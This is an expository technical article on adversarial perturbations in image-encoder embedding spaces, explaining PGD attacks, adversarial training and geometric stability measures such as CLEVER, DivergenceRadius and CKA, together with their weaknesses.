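# Adversarial Perturbations in Embedding Spaces: Geometric Measures of Robustness and How Well They Predict Task Behaviour

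## Embeddings, perturbations and two levels of robustness

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model computes from an input such as a photograph or a sentence. The encoder is the model, or the part of a model, that computes it. Developers train encoders to give related inputs embeddings that are close together, then build classifiers, search engines and other systems that use these embeddings.

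An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker optimises to cause the most harm within a set limit. In a system built on embeddings, this change first moves the embedding, which may then alter the system's answer. Measuring only the movement would give one robustness measure for every task that uses the encoder, but this works only if stable embeddings go along with stable answers.

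### One encoder, several heads

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image encoder, a network with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on images without captions or labels. Given a photograph of a horse in a field, the encoder outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for the whole picture and another vector for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

A head is the model that turns embeddings into answers for one task. A classifier takes the whole-picture vector and returns the label "horse". A segmentation head takes the patch vectors and assigns every pixel to horse, grass or sky. An image search needs no trained head, because it compares the horse picture's vector with the stored vectors of other pictures and returns the nearest ones. Siméoni and colleagues ran all three kinds of task on the same frozen encoder, meaning that training for a task did not change the encoder's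 weights. Their linear classifier correctly labelled 88.4% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Heads are usually much smaller than their encoders. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head with about 2.1 million parameters, 0.03% of the size of the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder it was added to. The DINOv3 segmentation head is one exception, with 927 million parameters.

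The simplest trained head is the linear probe, a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) gives its formula as

y = Wz

where z is the embedding and W is a table of weights with one row per class. The probe multiplies the embedding entry by entry with a class's row and adds up the products, and the class with the highest total wins. If w₁ is the row for "horse" and w₂ the row for "cow", the probe prefers "horse" as long as (w₁ − w₂) · z is positive. The points where this quantity is zero form a flat boundary through the embedding space. The distance from the horse's embedding to that boundary is its margin against "cow":

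margin = (w₁ − w₂) · z / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

Classification is also possible without a trained head. CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, embeds an image and the candidate labels in the same space and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that this "zero-shot" method has an accuracy of 68.38% on ImageNet for one large CLIP model.

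### Distance between embeddings

Two measures of closeness recur throughout the field. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the two vectors entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity compares directions only. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The two can disagree. If a perturbation doubled every number in the horse's embedding, cosine similarity to the original would still be 1, while the Euclidean distance would equal the full length of the original vector.

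Many systems scale every embedding to length one, and the disagreement then disappears, because for such vectors

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For vectors scaled to unit length, a cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.5 to a distance of 1. Both measures rank neighbours in the same order, so an image search returns the same pictures with either. The scaling discards each vector's original length, which a head trained on the unscaled vectors may have relied on.

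Images with close embeddings do not necessarily look alike. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that computer-vision researchers commonly used Euclidean distance between network features to approximate perceived difference, and that adversarial examples show this approximation is flawed.

### Perturbations and their budgets

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by slightly changing a real one in a way crafted to make the model give a wrong output. Researchers set a maximum size for the change, called the perturbation budget and written as ε (epsilon). They measure the change with a norm, which is a rule for calculating its size.

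Digital images commonly store each colour value of a pixel as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Models usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows every red, green and blue value in the image to change by up to 8 levels at once. For example, a brown pixel on the horse's flank with the values (120, 90, 60) may become (128, 82, 68) but not (129, 90, 60).

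The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it limits the total size but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Images in CIFAR-10, a popular test set, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, far above the L2 budget of 0.5 that robustness benchmarks use on the same images. However, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its range, which the L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Robustness figures for different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable.

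Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score w · x to explain how changes of 8 levels can do damage. If the attacker moves each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by 8/255 in this way shifts the score by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.12.

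Experiments on real networks show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked a small network for handwritten digits and reduced its accuracy to 0% with distortions of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A test with random noise can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

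### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for a harmful perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The user first chooses a loss, the number that the attack tries to maximize. With the settings from *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024), an attack on the horse photograph x with a budget of 8/255 would run as follows.

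1. Add random noise to the photograph, at most 8 levels up or down on each colour value.
2. Run the noisy picture through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each colour value the direction of change that would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by 2 levels in that direction, however steep or shallow the slope.
5. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8 levels, cut it back to 8. This is the projection. (Implementations normally also keep each value between 0 and 255.)
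6. Repeat from step 2 until 20 steps are complete.

In symbols, with δ for the perturbation and α for the step size, each round computes

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

The same loop can run two kinds of attack, depending on the loss. A task-level attack uses the classifier's training loss, which grows as the probability of the label "horse" falls. An embedding-level attack leaves out the head and uses the distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, where f is the encoder. This second attack needs the random start, because at δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero and its gradient gives no direction to move in.

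PGD finds a damaging perturbation but does not prove that no worse one exists. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave some reason to trust it. They restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would do no better. Still, accuracy under PGD is best treated as an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy.

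The same paper made PGD the core of a defence. In adversarial training, the developer perturbs each training image with an attack and then adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design scored 95.2% on unchanged images after ordinary training. Results have improved since then. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scores 93.6% on unchanged images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The best ImageNet model scores 78.8% and 62.12%, at the smaller budget of 4/255. The loss of accuracy on unchanged images has shrunk but remains. Across the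 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture.

### Changes without an attacker, and changes inside the model

Most changes to a photograph between camera and encoder, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, involve no attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally distinguishes robustness to these common perturbations from adversarial robustness. The first is a classifier's average performance over the kinds of change it is likely to encounter, and the second is its minimum performance over all changes within a budget. The paper's test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

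A model can perform well on average under perturbation and still perform very badly in the worst case. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, does well on ImageNet-C, yet Kowalczuk and colleagues used PGD to reduce the accuracy of linear classifiers on smaller DINOv2 encoders to almost zero. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still made networks considerably more stable under common perturbations.

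A researcher can also add a perturbation directly to a vector inside the model. This is easier to compute, but the altered vector may be one that no real photograph could produce, so success does not show that an attacker with access only to the input could do the same. A limit on the perturbation's size is also harder to define, because internal vectors, unlike pixel values, often have no fixed range. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of their hidden layers (the intermediate stages of computation), networks with unbounded activations ended up with activations so large that the perturbation was negligible by comparison. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found, on a network with bounded activations, that perturbing the higher layers was more useful in training than perturbing the input.

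### From wrong labels to borrowed embeddings

Attacks on learned classifiers such as spam filters go back to at least 2004, and Szegedy and colleagues extended them to deep networks in 2013. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in the L2 norm, that produced it. They got the image classifier AlexNet to label a series of correctly recognised pictures "ostrich" with changes that a person can hardly see.

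Another of their experiments is closer to present-day practice. They took a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube, and trained a car detector on its last layer without retraining the network itself. Tiny changes to the images still made the detector miss cars, even though the encoder had never learned the task. They also computed an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. Excluding the normalisation layers, the eight limits multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that a small limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

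Both attacks aimed at a wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the embedding. They took a source picture and an unrelated guide picture, and searched for a version of the source, within 10 levels per colour value, whose internal representation came as close as possible to the guide's:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(guide)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ < 10/255

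At the layer just before the class scores of Caffenet, a standard classifier of the time, the distance to the guide fell on average to 0.12 of its original value. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network never assigned the altered picture its source's label, and in 95% of cases it assigned the guide's, although the search for the perturbation did not use labels. For a search engine, nearest neighbours matter more than labels. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours, so a search using a picture of a horse altered in this way towards a picture of a dog would return dogs.

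Sabour and colleagues also investigated why the attack works. They found that the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues was not enough, because when they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the attack could not bring the distance below 80% of its starting value. Untrained networks with suitably chosen random weights were about as easy to manipulate as the trained one, which suggests that the architecture is at least part of the cause. The attack often failed on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters.

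*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) shows the converse failure. The researchers optimised one of two random images until its representation matched the other's, but the two images still looked completely different.

### Embedding-level and task-level robustness

Embedding displacement is the distance between an input's embeddings before and after a perturbation. Embedding-level robustness is how small this displacement stays for all perturbations within the budget, and it can be scored in several ways. Task-level robustness is how well a complete system, encoder and head together, keeps its performance under the same perturbations. When does robustness at one level imply robustness at the other?

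The effect of a displacement depends on its direction, on the margin and on the task. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the probe labelled an image "horse" whenever the first was positive. A horse at (3, 1) has a margin of 3. A perturbation that moved it to (3, 11) would displace it by 10 without changing the label, though an image search would probably return different pictures. A second horse at (0.2, 1) would lose its label if a displacement of 0.3 lowered its first number to −0.1. A segmentation head uses the patch vectors, which may move even when the whole-picture vector is steady.

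An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would have perfect embedding-level robustness, but no head could use its output to tell pictures apart. A useful measure therefore has to compare how far a perturbation moves an embedding with the distances between the embeddings of pictures that should be distinguishable.

Early on, some researchers assumed that the two levels were linked. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the representations of most adversarial images had moved away from their original class and towards the target class. It infers that other tasks built on the same representations, such as object detection and answering questions about images, would suffer too. This is plausible for large displacements towards another class, but it does not show that all tasks built on an encoder are robust when the displacements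 are small. In 2024, Kowalczuk and colleagues still described the transfer of adversarial robustness from one task to another as a major open question.

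## How the stability of an embedding is measured

Defining a stability score for an encoder means choosing which perturbations to apply, how to combine the results from many images, and what to compare the embeddings' movement with. Most scores start from the embeddings z₁, …, zₙ of n unchanged images and the embeddings z′₁, …, z′ₙ of their perturbed versions.

Some scores depend on the scale of the embedding space. If every number an encoder outputs were doubled, all distances would double, but a linear probe with halved weights would give exactly the same answers. A score that doubles with the distances cannot rank different encoders fairly.

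Rotating the clean and perturbed embeddings together preserves every distance and angle, so it changes none of the measures below. Rotating only the perturbed embeddings is a failure, because a head trained on the clean embeddings does not rotate with the perturbed ones. Measures that only compare distances among the clean embeddings with distances among the perturbed ones cannot detect this failure.

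| Measure | What it reports | If every embedding doubles | If only the perturbed embeddings rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw displacement | Distance from the clean to the perturbed embedding | Doubles | Changes |
| Normalised displacement | That distance relative to a typical distance between images | Same | Changes |
| Adversarial sensitivity score | Largest displacement within the budget, averaged over images | Doubles | Changes |
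| Local Lipschitz constant | Fastest rate of movement near an input | Doubles | Changes |
| Nearest-neighbour recovery | Share of perturbed embeddings whose original is still nearby | Same | Changes |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Difference between the two lists as clouds of points | Same, if the kernel width adapts | Usually changes |
| DivergenceRadius | Radius of the smallest ball around all versions of one image | Same, because it uses unit-length embeddings | Changes |
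| Similarity of dissimilarity matrices | Agreement between the two patterns of distances | Same | Same |
| CKA | Agreement between the two patterns of dot products | Same | Same |

### Raw and normalised displacement

Raw displacement is ‖z′ᵢ − zᵢ‖, usually averaged over the images. It has no natural unit, so Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, divide it by the median distance between clean embeddings:

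normalised displacement = mean of ‖z′ᵢ − zᵢ‖ / median of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

In one experiment, researchers trained 48 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 45 of them adversarially, and measured the embeddings at the last layer before the class scores. In one group of networks, an attack moved the embeddings by 3.36 on average. Dividing this by the median distance between clean embeddings, 23.1, gives a normalised displacement of 0.145. In another group the median was 29.7, so the same movement would have given 0.113.

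Dividing by the median distance between pairs of image embeddings removes the unit, but the median is a crude measure of scale. It mixes pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes, but errors depend on the distance to the nearest decision boundary. An encoder that spreads its embeddings widely along a direction no head uses gets a larger median, and so a better score, without becoming more stable in any useful sense.

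Cosine distance, 1 − cos(z′ᵢ, zᵢ), avoids the unit problem because it does not depend on vector length. However, for unit-length vectors it equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so moving such a vector ten times as far makes the cosine distance a hundred times as large.

The choice of distance measure affects a comparison in Raju (2026), *The Geometric Alignment Tax*. Raju changed one letter of a DNA sequence at a time and measured the average cosine shift in the embeddings of several DNA models. The shift was 0.0031 for DNABERT-2 and 0.000001 for Evo 2, a ratio of about 3,000. Raju contrasted this with a ratio of only 1.3 among three small models of a simulated physical system, but those figures are Euclidean. Converted to Euclidean distances between unit vectors, the DNA figures become roughly 0.079 and 0.0014, a ratio of about 56. This is still far larger than 1.3, but much of the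 original contrast came from using different measures.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, define an adversarial sensitivity (AS) score that searches for the worst case separately on every image:

AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖

The score requires images but no labels or head, so a developer can compute it before choosing a task. Nern and colleagues approximated the maximum with 20 steps of PGD, using the squared displacement as the loss.

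One of their encoders was adversarially trained on ImageNet. With a budget of 1/255, its AS score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. These scores are in the same units, so the attack moved the clothing pictures about 40 times as far as the ImageNet photographs. A second encoder, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, scored 2.11 on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 8/255. The 25-fold difference between the two encoders' Fashion-MNIST scores doesn't measure their relative stability, because their embedding spaces have different scales and the budgets were different.

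The score also depends on which norm limits the perturbation. In an experiment with drawings of simple shapes, Nern and colleagues compared an untrained network with an ordinarily trained one. The untrained network scored higher than the trained one under an L∞ attack (29.25 against 23.80) but lower under an L2 attack (1.69 against 3.15).

Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how the movement is distributed. An AS score of 1 may mean that every embedding can move by 1, or that one in ten can move by 10 and the rest not at all. The score also applies only to one fixed set of encoder weights. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, its score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.98 to 8.93.

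### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

The formula for the AS score contains a true maximum, which PGD may miss. The perturbation PGD finds lies within the budget, so the true maximum is at least as large as the measured displacement and may be much larger. If the worst perturbation of the horse photograph moved its embedding by 5 but the search stopped at a local peak of 3, the measured displacement would be 3. More steps or more random starts can raise the best value found but never lower it. Nern and colleagues chose the step size that gave the highest scores, which is the right way to tune an attack used for measurement, but the value found may still be below the true maximum.

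PGD gives only a lower bound on an encoder's worst-case displacement, so comparisons between encoders are less certain than they look. Suppose PGD finds a displacement of 3 on encoder A and 4 on encoder B, with both spaces on the same scale. B's worst case is at least 4, but A's could be 6 if following its gradients doesn't lead to the worst perturbation. The error always makes an encoder look more stable than it is, and it is largest for the encoders that are hardest to attack with gradients, which are not necessarily the most stable.

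### Local Lipschitz constants and CLEVER

An upper bound on displacement would need a limit on how fast the encoder's output can change. The local Lipschitz constant around an input x is the smallest number L for which

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖ for all a and b within a distance R of x

If L is 10, the budget is 0.5 and R is at least 0.5, no allowed perturbation can move the embedding by more than 5. The constant describes only the steepest place and direction near x, so the actual displacement may be far smaller. The constant also depends on the input's units. For the same encoder, it is 255 times as large when pixel values run from 0 to 1 as when they run from 0 to 255.

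Nern and colleagues describe computing this constant as intractable for general neural networks. Multiplying upper bounds for the individual layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet, gives a valid upper bound for the whole network, but it is usually too loose to be useful.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate the constant from samples instead. Their score, CLEVER, covers the complete classifier. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If g is 2 at the horse photograph and cannot fall faster than 40 per unit of perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than 2/40 = 0.05 can make the rival win. In general,

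CLEVER = g(x) / L̂, but at most R

where L̂ is the estimated largest gradient norm of g within the distance R. The norm of the gradient depends on the norm of the budget. An L2 budget goes with the L2 norm of the gradient, and an L∞ budget with the sum of its absolute values.

To obtain L̂, Weng and colleagues drew 1,024 random points around the image, computed the gradient at each and kept the largest norm. They repeated this 500 times and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard curve for maxima that have a finite upper limit, to the 500 results. The upper end of the fitted curve is L̂. Each pair of image and rival class takes 512,000 gradient computations. Doubling all class scores doubles both g and L̂, so CLEVER does not change. CLEVER includes the head, so it estimates task-level robustness, but the same sampling could estimate how fast an embedding changes with the input.

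CLEVER sometimes exceeds the size of a perturbation that works, which a true lower bound on the necessary perturbation could never do. Weng and colleagues compared it with a strong L2 attack on ImageNet classifiers. CLEVER was larger than the successful perturbation for at most 4% of images on two networks, but for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3, depending on the rival class. They report that the excess was fairly small in those cases.

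Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER's error has no limit. A step placed before a vulnerable network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network behaves almost exactly as before, but its output is now flat between the levels, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. L̂ becomes zero, and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. Because CLEVER formally requires a function without jumps, Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which can be so narrow that the samples almost never land on one. Goodfellow therefore distinguishes CLEVER's estimate of a bound from an actual bound.

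*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses raw class scores, which do not flatten out as probabilities do, and that random points around an image will probably fall outside a small region with misleading gradients. This is a fair answer for networks whose gradients vanish by accident in one place, but not for the ramps, which are everywhere. The paper also treats layers without usable gradients as a remaining problem. CLEVER gives a reasonable estimate of stability for a network that nobody has built to defeat it, but it cannot certify stability.

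### Neighbours and whole clouds

For a search engine, a natural measure is whether the perturbed embedding still finds its original. The k-nearest-neighbour recovery rate is

Rₖ = share of images i for which zᵢ is among the k clean embeddings nearest to z′ᵢ

Ismalej and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,000 test images, so an encoder that placed perturbed images at random would recover about 1% of the originals. The recovery rate uses only the order of distances, so it needs no normalisation. But it depends on how crowded the space is. A displacement that leaves the original as the nearest neighbour among a thousand images may push it out of the ten nearest among a billion. Hubs, which are items that appear in unusually many neighbour lists, can also distort the result.

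Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two lists as clouds of points. It uses a kernel, a function that turns a distance into a similarity:

k(u, v) = exp(−γ ‖u − v‖²)

MMD² = average k within the clean list + average k within the perturbed list − 2 × average k between the lists

The kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones, and the constant γ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Ismalej and colleagues set γ to one divided by the squared median distance in the data, so that rescaling the space doesn't change the result. If the clouds coincide, the terms cancel and MMD is zero.

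MMD does not depend on which perturbed embedding belongs to which image. If a perturbation swapped the embeddings of horse images with those of dog images, the clean and perturbed sets of embeddings would be identical and MMD would be zero, although every classification would be wrong.

To judge whether an MMD value is more than chance, Ismalej and colleagues pooled the two lists, split them randomly in half 1,000 times, and took the share of splits that gave a value at least as large as the p-value. Each perturbed embedding usually lies close to its own original, so the real split is more balanced than most random ones, and the test is less likely to detect a shift. Many of the reported p-values are 1.000, which would be odd for two independent samples.

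Their results show that the measures can disagree on the same embeddings. On networks without adversarial training, a mild attack with a budget of 4/255 gave a normalised displacement of 0.073. All perturbed images still recovered their originals and the MMD p-value was 0.918, so only displacement showed a change. On networks with adversarial training, a stronger attack of 16/255 gave a displacement of 0.145. The average p-value of 0.009 indicated that the embeddings had shifted as a whole, but 99.3% of images still recovered their originals.

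These figures come from the networks' 64-dimensional embeddings. The main results of Ismalej and colleagues use a three-dimensional map of those embeddings, where average recovery falls as low as 30% for one type of training. Reducing 64 dimensions to three can change both distances and neighbours, so a recovery rate measured on the map depends on the map as well as the network.

### DivergenceRadius

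The measures so far compare an input with one perturbed version. Common perturbations come in many strengths, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* scores the whole range at once. For one image and one kind of change, such as JPEG compression, let K be the set of allowed strengths, including no change at all. The encoder turns these versions of the image into a set of embeddings, all scaled to length one. The paper considers three scores, each running from 0 (stable) to 1 (unstable):

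cosine measure = (1 − lowest cosine between any two of the embeddings) / 2

Euclidean measure = (largest distance between any two of the embeddings) / 2

DivergenceRadius = radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings

The centre of the ball can be any point in the space and need not be an embedding. The paper lists five properties that a score should have:

1. Bounded domain: the score always lies between 0 and 1.
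2. Monotonicity: allowing more strengths never makes the encoder look more stable.
3. Best robustness: the score is 0 if all versions have the same embedding.
4. Worst robustness: the score is 1 if the embeddings of some of the versions add up to the zero vector, so that they balance around the origin.
5. Rotational invariance: rotating the embedding space does not change the score.

The cosine and Euclidean measures have all of these except worst robustness. Three vectors in a plane, each 120 degrees from the other two, are enough to show it:

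(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

Three unit vectors 120° apart add up to zero, so their score should be 1. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so the cosine measure is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The distance between any two is √3, so the Euclidean measure is √3/2, or about 0.87. The smallest ball containing all three is centred on the origin and has radius 1, so DivergenceRadius is 1.

The two pairwise measures fail because they depend only on the most distant pair. Removing the third vector leaves them at 0.75 and 0.87, although the embeddings now cover much less of the circle. DivergenceRadius falls from 1 to 0.87. Transforming the cosine measure does not help, because any strictly increasing function that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 must turn 0.75 into something below 1. The Euclidean measure is one such transformation, since for unit-length vectors it equals the square root of the cosine measure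 (√0.75 ≈ 0.87).

DivergenceRadius has all five properties, which is easy to prove. All embeddings have length 1, so a ball of radius 1 around the origin contains them, and the score cannot exceed 1. Adding strengths cannot shrink the radius, because a ball that contains the embeddings for a set of strengths also contains those for any subset. If all embeddings coincide, a ball of radius 0 contains them, so the score is 0. A rotation moves the smallest ball without changing its size.

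Worst robustness takes one more step. Suppose m embeddings u₁, …, uₘ add up to zero and a ball with centre c and radius r contains them. Then for each of them

‖uᵢ − c‖² = 1 − 2 uᵢ · c + ‖c‖² ≤ r²

Adding the m inequalities removes the middle term, because the uᵢ sum to zero, and leaves m + m‖c‖² ≤ m r², or r² ≥ 1 + ‖c‖². The radius is therefore at least 1, and since it cannot exceed 1, it is exactly 1.

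The main benefit of the extra property is mathematical consistency. The ball must contain the most distant pair, so DivergenceRadius is never smaller than the Euclidean measure. By Jung's theorem, it is at most about 26% larger for five embeddings. For two embeddings, the two scores are equal. According to the paper, the worst case never occurred in its experiments, and the cosine measure tracked losses of accuracy about as well as DivergenceRadius did.

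DivergenceRadius also has limits that the five properties do not cover. It treats the original image like any other version, so if the original and a compressed version lie at opposite edges of the ball, the displacement between them is twice the radius. One extreme version can determine the result even if all the others do not move. The score is also computed without reference to other images, so an encoder that maps all photographs into a narrow cone gets a small radius for each of them. The third property even requires a perfect score of 0 for an encoder with a constant output.

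When there is a finite list of strengths, Welzl's algorithm, a standard way to find the smallest enclosing ball, gives the radius exactly. Many strengths, such as the amount of noise, vary continuously, so the researchers computed the score from a sample. In a test with JPEG compression on a CLIP encoder, the average radius rose with the number of sampled strengths and levelled off after about 5 evenly spaced values or about 20 random ones. They used 5 evenly spaced values from then on. By monotonicity, the sampled radius is again a lower bound on the true one. The gap is probably small for a smooth, one-dimensional setting like compression quality. It would be far more serious for adversarial perturbations, where the set of allowed changes has as many dimensions as the image has colour values.

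### Comparing whole patterns of distances

Another family of measures tests whether the images keep the same relations to one another, for example whether the two horses are still closer to each other than to the dog. These measures never compare a perturbed embedding with its own original.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table of the distances between all pairs of images in one list. Raju uses cosine distance to compute one RDM from the clean embeddings and one from the perturbed embeddings, and takes the Spearman correlation between them. This correlation compares only the ranking of the entries, so a result of 1 means the perturbation left the order of all distances unchanged. The result is still 1 if every distance has doubled, or if all perturbed embeddings have rotated together away from the clean ones.

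To look for such a rotation, Raju subtracts the mean from each list and finds the rotation and scaling R* that best fits the perturbed embeddings Z′ back onto the clean ones Z. The share of the gap that this removes is

ρ = 1 − ‖Z − R*Z′‖ / ‖Z − Z′‖

The test case was ESM-2, a family of protein models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. When 1% of each protein's amino acids were swapped, a composite stability score that includes RDM similarity fell from 0.463 for the smallest model to 0.391 for the 3-billion model, then recovered to 0.445 for the largest. Raju calls the recovery an illusion and argues that the largest model's embeddings had drifted as a block, because its ρ was about 5%, compared with under 2% for models up to 650 million parameters. The data support this only in part. The 3-billion model had a ρ of 5.2%, yet its score did not recover, and a ρ of 5% means that 95% of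 the gap remained after the best rotation. RDM similarity mathematically cannot detect drift as a block, but such drift does not seem to explain this curve.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common measure of this family. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to neural-network research to compare layers and networks. Write the clean embeddings as the rows of a table X and the perturbed ones as the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

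CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the same as multiplying out the dot products between all pairs of images in each list and taking the cosine between the two resulting tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either list has no effect, but stretching one direction more than another does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They proved that any index unaffected by every invertible linear change gives the same value to all embeddings, whatever they contain, once the embeddings have at least as many independent directions as there are images.

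Researchers have since found several weaknesses in CKA. The most important one for measuring perturbations may be that CKA hardly reacts to small changes. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that 1 − CKA is at most 2η², where η is the relative change in the table of dot products. In one of its comparisons between two language models, the table changed by 5.6% and CKA was still 0.9992. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar squared relationship and counts a layer as affected when its average CKA falls below 0.95. At a CKA of 0.95, the two tables, each scaled to length one, are already 0.32 apart.

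However, moving just one embedding can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose 1,000 images have embeddings that spread equally in 64 directions, and a perturbation moves one of them very far away. That image then dominates the table of dot products, and CKA falls towards √64/1,000, or 0.008, although the other 999 embeddings have not moved. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) shows more generally that it is often easy to change the CKA value without substantially changing what a model does.

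Strong enough noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates that irrelevant noise can reduce the CKA of otherwise identical representations to the order of √(k/P), for k meaningful dimensions and P inputs. With 10 meaningful dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. The noise would not affect the output of a head that gives the noisy directions no weight.

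The usual CKA estimator inflates similarity when the number of inputs is limited, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). For two sets of n unrelated random vectors with p dimensions, the expected CKA is roughly p/(p + n). An encoder with 4,096 outputs, tested on 1,000 images, could therefore score about 0.8 even if the perturbation had replaced every embedding with random numbers. An unbiased estimator corrects this, so a score near zero means no more agreement than chance.

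CKA and neighbour measures can also disagree without either being wrong. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching all distances in a way that preserves their order can change CKA without changing any image's neighbours. Such a change would not affect a search system that returns the nearest items, but it may well affect a classifier with a fixed boundary.

### What mean-centring does to the results

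According to *The Confidence Score* (2026), the older kernel alignment was sensitive to the mean, and CKA removes this sensitivity by subtracting the mean. Ordinary cosine similarity has the same sensitivity. Suppose the clean embedding of a horse image is (10, 1), its perturbed embedding is (10, −1), and the average embedding of all images is (10, 0). The cosine between the two horse embeddings is 99/101, or 0.98, so the encoder looks very stable. Subtracting the average changes them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The Euclidean distance between them is 2 both before and after the subtraction.

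The first result is high because all embeddings share a large common component, which makes even unrelated images look similar. This is one form of anisotropy (an uneven spread over the directions of the space). Centring can also raise a cosine, if the mean lies far from both embeddings on the same side. A cosine similarity of 0.98 therefore means little unless the researchers also report the typical cosine between unrelated images, or at least whether they centred the embeddings first. Centring vectors after scaling them to unit length changes their lengths, so the simple conversion between cosine and distance no longer works.

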